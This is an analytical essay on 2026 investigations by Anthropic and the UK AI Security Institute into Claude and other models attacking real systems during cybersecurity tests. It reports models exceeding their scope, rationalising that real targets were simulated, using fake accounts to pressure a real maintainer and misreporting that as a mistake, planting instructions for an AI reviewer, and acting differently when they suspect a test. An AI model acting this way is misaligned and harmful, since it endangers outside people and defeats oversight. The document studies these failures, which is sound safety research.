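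Considering the situation corrects the habit that Jones and Harris found of explaining an act by the actor's disposition, but the situation cannot fully explain behavior. In the shutdown experiments, 13 models faced the same blocked goal and the same unprotected script, so the situation cannot explain why some interfered with shutdown much more often than others. But "Model X resists shutdown" is too broad when moving one sentence from the user's message to the system prompt changes the result. A defensible statement about disposition includes its conditions, for example that a model often disables a shutdown script when it has work left and the order to allow shutdown is in its system prompt. Including the conditions is clumsier than saying the model "has a survival instinct", but it lets another evaluator test the claim.

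The disposition may not matter much for preventing the next incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on a theory of crime that assumes there will be likely offenders and concentrates on targets and guards. The Navy eventually took a similar approach when it redesigned its battleships' powder bags to remove the loose layer of pellets, which made an accident less likely whatever Hartwig had been like. But the new bags would not have stopped a sailor with a bomb, and a developer cannot learn from a better firewall whether the model behind it is safe to release.

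## One AI incident diagnosed twice: from the log, then by experiment

The Navy took two years to withdraw its verdict on Clayton Hartwig. Anthropic withdrew a verdict on its own models after six weeks. On July 30, 2026, it announced that three break-ins by Claude models came mostly from badly configured tests, and on September 9 it concluded that the models had been at fault too. The logs had not changed, but Anthropic had read them more closely. It had also put the models back into the same situation with some details altered, which no investigator could do with Hartwig.

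### The July verdict

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve searching for hidden information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, led to a configuration mistake that left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline but had not told them which systems were off limits.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information in its intended target and attacked a real company with almost the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into a stranger's system after its own target went offline.

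Anthropic began its review on July 23, found the three incidents by the next day and published its account within a week. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It based this mainly on what the models had written, which described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic thought this was arguably reasonable given what it had told them. It added that designers of such tests include realistic details on purpose, so a realistic target would not show a model that it had left the test.

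Anthropic also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, wrote that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was online but then concluded that it was not. The research model, the newest, identified a real company and stopped. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that these were three isolated cases and that it would need more tests to be confident.

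The July report itself contained some of the evidence against this verdict. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was 2026. Anthropic did say that the model had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. But Anthropic took the model's written conclusion to be what the model believed, much as a coroner might accept the reasons given in a suicide note.

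### The withdrawal

The diagnosis changed in two steps. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two failings in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic called these findings preliminary and still thought the test set-up had contributed. It left open whether the models had realized they were online and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

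Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, withdrew the July interpretation. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm).

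The new diagnosis was harsher but still limited. Anthropic found no sign of scheming or of coordination between agents, and it still considered the configuration error the immediate cause. The question was why the models had continued after the error gave them access.

### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic first reread the log, pairing each action with the reasoning written before it. This shows the stated reasons for the actions, but it identifies the actual causes only to the extent that the reasoning is accurate and complete.

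Researchers also questioned the models by cutting a log off at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human, and collecting the model's answer. The wording affected the answers. "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Anthropic worried that the answers might be biased in the same way as the reasoning.

In the replays, an LLM judge recorded whether the model still took the harmful action after researchers had edited the log. Some replays covered a single turn. In longer ones, another Claude model simulated the results of the tool calls, which may not have resembled real results. A replay also starts from a log that already contains misconduct, so the model may just be continuing that misconduct.

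Finally, Anthropic used two tools to examine the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of text, but it can confabulate, fluently describing things that aren't there. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It gives only single-word scores, which are hard to interpret.

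Anthropic says it trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a strange preference, since relying on the model's own account produced the mistake in July. Anthropic's more useful advice is to put more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because LLM judges did most of the classifying and staff could not check all of it.

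Two experiments replayed Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. In one, the model took actions outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays over five turns. In the other, it went ahead on the next turn in about 77 percent. The experiments presumably counted different things as going ahead. A reader who saw only one of them would judge the likelihood of the act quite differently from a reader who saw only the other.

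### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Mythos 5 might have failed to see that it was online because it could not tell a real system from a simulated one. To test this, Anthropic showed each tool result from the log to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only three results, about 1 percent, that way. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

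Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Each copy saw only a single result, so unlike the original, it had not read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has a reason to take a realistic web page for a good imitation, and a good simulation can produce hundreds of realistic pages as easily as one. The copies also had to answer a question that nobody had asked the original, but this matters less. Even leaving out the results on which Mythos 5 took no position, it read only about 1.5 percent of the rest as real.

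This defence gets weaker as the run goes on. Mythos 5's plan came to require steps that a test of this kind would be unlikely to include, such as looking for cryptocurrency. Yet the model never systematically checked whether the systems it was dealing with were real.

The model's answers also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the log at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to 15 percent within about 180 more actions and was close to zero when the model published the package. It later jumped to about 40 percent, immediately after the software condensed the earlier part of the log to save space. This suggests that the answers depended on the text in front of the model, which by then included many of its own assurances that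 nothing was real.

Anthropic found a similar effect when it inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next move, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped in 55 percent, and with three turns, in 40 percent. Without a reminder it never stopped. The percentages are round, so each condition probably had only about 20 replays, but a fall from 90 to 40 percent is still unlikely to be chance. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

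### Changing the evidence

The replays that most undermined the July verdict began at two early points in the run, one when Mythos 5 was still exploring what it could reach and one when it was about to settle on its plan. Anthropic edited the tool results to look more clearly real or more clearly fake, for example by changing the certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In replays from the later point, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 percent with the original log and in 88 percent with the more realistic evidence. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of those replays whichever evidence it had seen, and in 74 to 89 percent of replays from the earlier point. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked like either the real one or a very complete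 simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, making it doubt this should have made it hold back more often. It did not, which gave Anthropic evidence against its earlier explanation. In the original log, the model hardly ever took the possibility of a real target seriously, so rereading the log could not have shown what the model would do in that case.

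Anthropic next removed the doubt by adding a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a copy. After that, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So the model took some account of whether its targets were real, but it seems to have required near certainty before it would stop.

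Mythos 5 may also have treated the added line as an order. Network software does not normally report that a host is real, so a model could take such a sentence for a message from the people running the test. The result would then show that Mythos 5 obeys a clear hint from its operators, which is reassuring in a test but less so when no operator is watching.

Neither reading excuses what the model did under uncertainty. A demolition foreman who admits there is a one in ten chance that someone is inside a house, and knocks it down anyway, is reckless even if he believes the house is empty. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely real harm was, it sometimes gave odds of about one in ten. When researchers then asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission and described the environment as certainly simulated in 56 percent of cases. It stopped or cut back its plans in only 7 percent.

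### Whether the model meant what it wrote

The charge of recklessness does not depend on whether Mythos 5 was sincere. Anthropic also investigated its sincerity, but the evidence on that question is much weaker.

When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could be doing real harm, 13 percent of the answers acknowledged that they could. That rose to 27 percent when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. A person who admits more in private than in public is usually holding something back, and Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. But promising privacy could also lead a model to produce a confession, because it implies that there is something to confess.

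Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers given right after dangerous actions and 17 percent of answers given after harmless ones. If the model were justifying what it had just done, we would expect it to acknowledge harm less often after dangerous actions, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence of this.

The activations contained hints that the model had unstated doubts about whether the environment was simulated. In sentences that called it simulated, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored slightly higher than usual on the template lens, at 11.6 percent of positions compared with 8.2 percent in matched text. The autoencoder's descriptions included some sign that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) in which the model had explicitly called it simulated. Interpreting that figure requires knowing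 how often the tool gives the same sign when a model has no doubt that it is looking at a realistic imitation. Without that comparison, the result has the same weakness as the deception probes that Gupta and colleagues tested, which may have responded to a topic rather than to a state of the model.

In 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4 percent, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising. Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and was going to continue afterwards. Anthropic considers the activation results inconclusive on their own and says it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

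Whether or not it was sincere, the model's reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors and the company's July investigators.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

In July, Opus 4.7's log had looked the worst of the three. The model wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and it attacked the site anyway. When Anthropic asked the model at various points whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 percent of the time.

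But Opus 4.7 also answered yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had permission, and was unsure the rest of the time. When Anthropic had it estimate how likely three descriptions of the target system were, it gave an average of 47 percent to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to it. This mistake differs from Mythos 5's, because Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the target but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack it.

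The replays support this interpretation. Anthropic edited the log in three ways and counted how often the model acted against the company's site.

| Version of the log | Acted against the site | Went beyond reading pages or data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 21% |
| With a registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| With a notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
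| With a message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. With so few replays, a moderate effect of the registration record could have gone unnoticed, but not an effect as large as the notice's. Anthropic had expected the record to make no difference because the model already accepted that the company was real.

Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it hardly ever checked its assumption. It questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. When researchers asked who had given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had no such permission. The question was leading, but since Opus 4.7 could answer it correctly when asked, it could also have raised it unprompted.

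### A retreat that rarely recurred

The internal research model had given Anthropic its best reason for optimism. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model then spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) testing whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later, after breaking into an outside system, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

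Its tests had been more careful than anything Mythos 5 did, but it also favored the convenient answer. Separate copies judged 66 percent of the evidence from this stage to be signs of a real internet, while the original had judged 31 percent to be. When Anthropic replayed the stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, letting it take up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5 percent of these replays, so the log had probably recorded a rare outcome, which nobody could have known from a single run.

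A low chance of stopping can still add up over a long run. If every further ten actions gave the model a new and independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and about a 94 percent chance within 500. But if a model that has carried on once is likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth, though the momentum effect is a reason to fear the second.

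Whether the model stopped depended on signs that the situation was real. When researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, or made other details look fake, the model never stopped. It also never stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, and it always stopped when they began it with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening, it stopped 14 percent of the time, so writing the start of the model's reasoning may have had some effect by itself. The July report was right that this model could respond to signs of reality, but the replays showed that it did not do so reliably.

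Anthropic also changed the instructions so that the model could end the exercise, without penalty, if a fault had made it impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that started where its target disappeared. It gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of the replays that started where it was debating whether the internet was real. Without this option, it kept looking for other targets. When Anthropic gave it unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone but still always looked for simulated ones. These results support Lemieux and Abouzeid's advice to give agents a permitted way out when the approved route to a goal is blocked.

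The research model agreed at least partly every time it was asked whether it had been biased, and in 28 percent of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. The question had already described the bias, so agreement alone is weak evidence. Comparing models is more informative. When Anthropic asked about bias at the decisive points in the logs, Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23 percent of its answers about its own run, the lowest rate of any model on any of the three logs.

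In all three logs, a model encountered signs that a system was real, gave a reason why attacking it was acceptable, and went ahead. The replays revealed differences between the three cases.

| Model | What Anthropic concluded in July | What stopped it in replays | What usually did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Knew the target was real and continued | Being told that it had no permission | More proof that the company was real |
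| Mythos 5 | Argued itself back into a simulation | An outright statement that the host was real, or a reminder of scope just before it acted | Realistic but less explicit evidence |
| Research model | Realised the target was real and stopped | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real, or an approved way to give up | Recognising a real company's name |

These differences affect what a developer should do. Clear notices about permission would have restrained Opus 4.7, but relying on Mythos 5 to notice that a website looked real would not have worked. In July Anthropic had singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that continued after learning that its target was probably real, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5.

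### Other models in the same position

Anthropic obtained something like a control group by replaying the logs with models that had not produced them. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back every time, and most other models did so 53 to 67 percent of the time.

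The situation therefore did not force the act. But no model was safer than the others in every log. Opus 5 always held back in Mythos 5's log but almost never in the research model's. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, holding back in roughly 75 to 85 percent of replays across all three logs. At the point where the research model retreated, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 percent of replays, compared with 5.5 percent for the research model, and most of the others never stopped.

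The comparison somewhat favors the models that didn't produce the logs. Anthropic chose these logs because the original models had misbehaved in them, and only the original models were continuing their own reasoning. Anthropic accepts that a model's single turn in another model's log doesn't reliably show what it would have done from the start.

It therefore built simulated exercises that each model could run from the beginning. The exercises also drew on an incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separately. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The software that ran the exercises actively tried to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every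 harmful run, the model wrote that either the systems or the people it dealt with were fake, which was true in these exercises. The result supports the view that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to such conduct, but it cannot show what the model does when it mistakes real systems or people for fake ones.

Anthropic also investigated how the model had come to be like this, but did not find a definite cause. In one experiment, it resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's training and added more exercises that taught appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the final training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the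 model lazy. It now thinks this was probably a mistake.

### How far the September verdict can be trusted

The training records also suggest a milder explanation than bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one has usually been right. Anthropic itself raises the possibility that Mythos 5 carried this assumption into a setting where it was false, without the task influencing it to do so.

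It would explain some of the results well, especially the gap between 79 and 1 percent, since the copies that judged single results were not working through an exercise. It does less to explain the results for the scope reminders, which concerned what the model was allowed to touch and lost their effect over a few turns whether or not the internet was real. Nor does it explain why Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment just as often after writing that the target might be real. So the finding of recklessness is well supported, at least for Mythos 5 in exercises like this one. The finding of biased reasoning is plausible, but an honest and stubborn expectation could account for part of the apparent bias.

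The stronger claim, that Mythos 5 knew it was online and wrote otherwise, has little support. The evidence for it is a rise from 13 to 27 percent in answers to a question that may have invited the change, and activation readings that have innocent explanations. Anthropic words this part cautiously, saying that the model's confidence was "perhaps not genuine". Someone who reads only that the reasoning was biased could easily think that Anthropic had caught the model lying.

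One check on the activation readings is weaker than it looks. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model wrote that it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task, usually arguing that its targets were simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalising in 10 of the 210. Anthropic then found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If these were the remaining 15 answers, they would show no sign about half the time by chance, even at the same rate of 10 in 210.

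In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times and in the meantime broke into an outside system. Anthropic is less concerned about this case, largely because the model had tried to stop. However, it has only read the log and asked the model questions, without running replays, so this conclusion has the same kind of basis as the one it withdrew. The model's attempts to stop might be as unreliable as the research model's retreat.

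Anthropic was also judging its own product both times. In July it put much of the blame on a configuration error, which suits a developer better than a fault in its model. Its September conclusion was less convenient and is somewhat more credible for that reason. But Anthropic also reported that the newest models do better and that current training methods can probably deal with the problem, which a company would also like to be true. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as names for patterns, not as traits, and that is sensible until someone outside the company has repeated the experiments.

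### The outside investigation

In July, Anthropic was still discussing an outside review with METR, which was to include access to all the transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. By September, the two had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may also read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

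No report on the incidents seems to have appeared by early December 2026. METR has published other work on Anthropic, but none of it settles the question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's own risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, and if it does the same with the incident report, readers will have to take some of the findings on trust. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

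Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can already check Anthropic's interpretation of the reasoning in it. To repeat the replays, they would also need access to the model. An investigator with that access could start with the experiments that the September verdict most depends on. They could run these at more than two points in the log, and present the evidence that the system is real in a form that does not read like a message from the examiner.

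## How far a replay can replace an examination

A replay is the closest evaluators can get to examining a patient. It gives the same model the same text, and Anthropic's September verdict depends on it. But it doesn't put the model back in the original situation. Evaluators can't responsibly let a model attack a real company again, so another program has to simulate the results of its actions. The model may notice this, or guess that someone is testing it. As in Anthropic's replays, the log may also already contain misconduct for the model to continue, sometimes written by another model.

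The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into all of these problems in 2026 when it investigated an incident in its own tests.

### Fake accounts on GitHub

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic had connected its exercises to the internet by mistake. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

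In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person unconnected to the exercise, into accepting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when someone pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The project never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

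In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the only intended solution. AISI thinks this made misconduct more likely but doesn't fully explain it, because models also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. One bad run could therefore make others more likely, much as one informant's story can spread through a family before the interviews for a psychological autopsy.

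In August AISI could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real. It returned to the question in October.

### Sixteen corrections

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. The replays relied on compaction, a routine feature of long runs in which the software replaces the log with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited it, let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and had another model invent the results of its actions. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked it questions about the maintainer.

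The original summary called the people involved "personas", which implied that they were invented. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every version, so even the version without clarifications was less misleading than what Mythos 5 had read in July. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays at each even number of clarifications from zero to 16, for a total of 225 per model.

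Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, which would be unlikely if its true rate of continuing were much below 90 percent. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo what the model had already done to the maintainer. This stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays.

The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays of the earlier incident, in which a one-line note that a host was real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. There are at least two possible reasons. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, a looser definition than publishing a package. AISI's clarifications were also scattered through long notes that still listed the next steps of the attack in order of priority. A model relying on those notes would find them contradictory, because they put the maintainer out of bounds but also listed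 what to do to the maintainer next. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on scope would usually be in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary.

This doesn't excuse the model, because according to one clarification the attack could not reach the hidden information, so continuing was pointless as well as harmful. But the experiment shows what Mythos 5 does with a plan already in its notes, which isn't quite the same as what it does when it learns that a target is real.

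### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

Mythos 5's conduct did not change as the clarifications accumulated, but after about four of them it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

The gap is the study's most important finding. Mythos 5 may have had the relevant judgement available while it worked and disregarded it, or it may not have made the judgement until someone asked. Many drivers who would call texting at the wheel dangerous do it anyway, mostly without thinking about the danger at the time. The second reading has some support, because across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

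On either reading, an interview with the model would have been a poor guide to its conduct. Fukui made a similar objection to the psychiatric sessions with Claude Mythos Preview. A clinician who suspects that a patient is playing down symptoms can check with the family, and here the replay serves as that check.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and catalogued 15 bad arguments in the models' replies. In 90 percent of its replies, Mythos 5 took a file named CLAUDE.md as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the exercise's designers. Such files hold instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and many human programmers keep one. In 34 percent, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

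All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. AISI concludes that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", accepting conclusions because they let it finish the task.

Part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real in July, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. The researchers also built their list from what the models had said, instead of deciding in advance what would count as a bad argument on either side. Stronger evidence comes from replays with all 16 clarifications, in which the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. Yet when another model assessed the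 new information in those 25 replays, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5's answers therefore shifted against the evidence, which matches the momentum that Anthropic had seen in its own replays.

Claude Opus 5 made that assessment. It also invented the tool results, classified the models' behaviour and was itself one of the models under test. If it shares blind spots with Mythos 5, as models from the same developer often do, it may have misjudged some of the runs. Such errors are unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 18 to one, but adding a second judge from another company would have been an easy precaution.

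### Other models, with and without a head start

Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, showed the same kind of gap between conduct and answers as Mythos 5. They often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most slight for the others. Asking about harm may prompt a concern that the narrower question does not.

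All these replays came from one transcript, and every model started with an attack already under way. AISI therefore also ran a larger test with 100 invented scenarios. In each, a model received a cybersecurity challenge and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and could choose whether to target someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

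| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

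Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued an attack already in progress, but almost never carried one through from the start. Although the first test counted preparing an attack and the second counted only attempted delivery, the contrast suggests that misconduct in the context strongly influences a model's behavior, and that a replay from the middle of a bad log can make a model look much worse than it would be on its own.

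The two zeros at the bottom of the table also mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. If these reasons are accurate, a more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same disposition could be dangerous. A coroner's records similarly don't distinguish people who never wanted to die from people who lacked the means. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low for another reason. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs filled the available context before they were due to end.

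### Two assessments of the same transcripts

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI. It agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved the most aggressively of the models compared and that newer models did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package, but thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

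Anthropic also examined the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. These runs usefully supplement AISI's replays, which all started from the worst transcript.

The two organisations discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels, and their disagreements are more informative.

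One question is where the bad reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may favour models that believe whatever allows them to finish a task, though they admit their evidence is indirect because they lack information about the training. Anthropic, which has that information, had looked for such an effect after the earlier incidents. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that its training directly rewards them. Training could still have an indirect effect. For example, a model could learn persistence in training and reason badly only when persistence conflicts with a rule.

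The other disagreement is about why newer models attacked less. In September Anthropic proposed that updated training had caused a general decline in biased reasoning, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic's October assessment again suggests better training may have helped. AISI says it can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested.

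### Better conduct or better guessing

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. AISI distinguishes it from simulation awareness, the belief that the surroundings are fake, because the two can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its target is fake may attack when it would not have attacked a real one, so the test overestimates the danger. A model may also behave well because it thinks its alignment is being checked, in which case the test underestimates the danger.

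GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of simulation awareness. In 89 percent of runs, it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the others. It was right, which makes its rate of 32 percent hard to interpret, so AISI left it out of the main results from the incident replays.

Evaluation awareness is the greater difficulty with the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when asked afterwards what the purpose was, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. Later Claude models mentioned the possibility much more often during runs. AISI's reading of the transcripts suggests that this partly explains why Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

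Other experiments indicate that such suspicions can affect behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed passages of a model's reasoning in which it recognised a test, and less common when they inserted such passages. But suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's model Muse Spark named the organisations testing it, called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and still took covert actions.

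Some arithmetic shows how much evaluation awareness would have to explain. If a is the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, then:

observed rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test. Its observed rate was 0.3 percent. If it suspected a test in 90 percent of runs, its rate in the other 10 percent would be 0.3 / 0.1, or 3 percent. Its rate in unsuspecting runs would equal Mythos 5's 60 percent only if it suspected a test in about 99.5 percent of runs. The same calculation for Opus 5, with an observed rate of 1 percent, gives about 98 percent.

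Evaluation awareness could therefore account for the whole improvement only if it was almost universal. That is possible, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic that include unwritten suspicion. Anthropic's investigators, who could examine the models' internal states, judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 32 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for the later Mythos 5.2. Those audits used different scenarios, and a strange cybersecurity exercise may arouse more suspicion, but the figures are far below 98 percent. Better training or something else besides suspicion probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

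The two explanations also overlap, because training a model on many exercises about respecting limits may teach it both to respect limits and to recognise such exercises. A lower rate in a test can't show whether the good conduct continues when the model sees no sign of a test, which is what matters for safety. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but hardly estimates how much this awareness changes its behaviour. Editing the reasoning, as in the FAR.AI talk, would be one way to estimate this.

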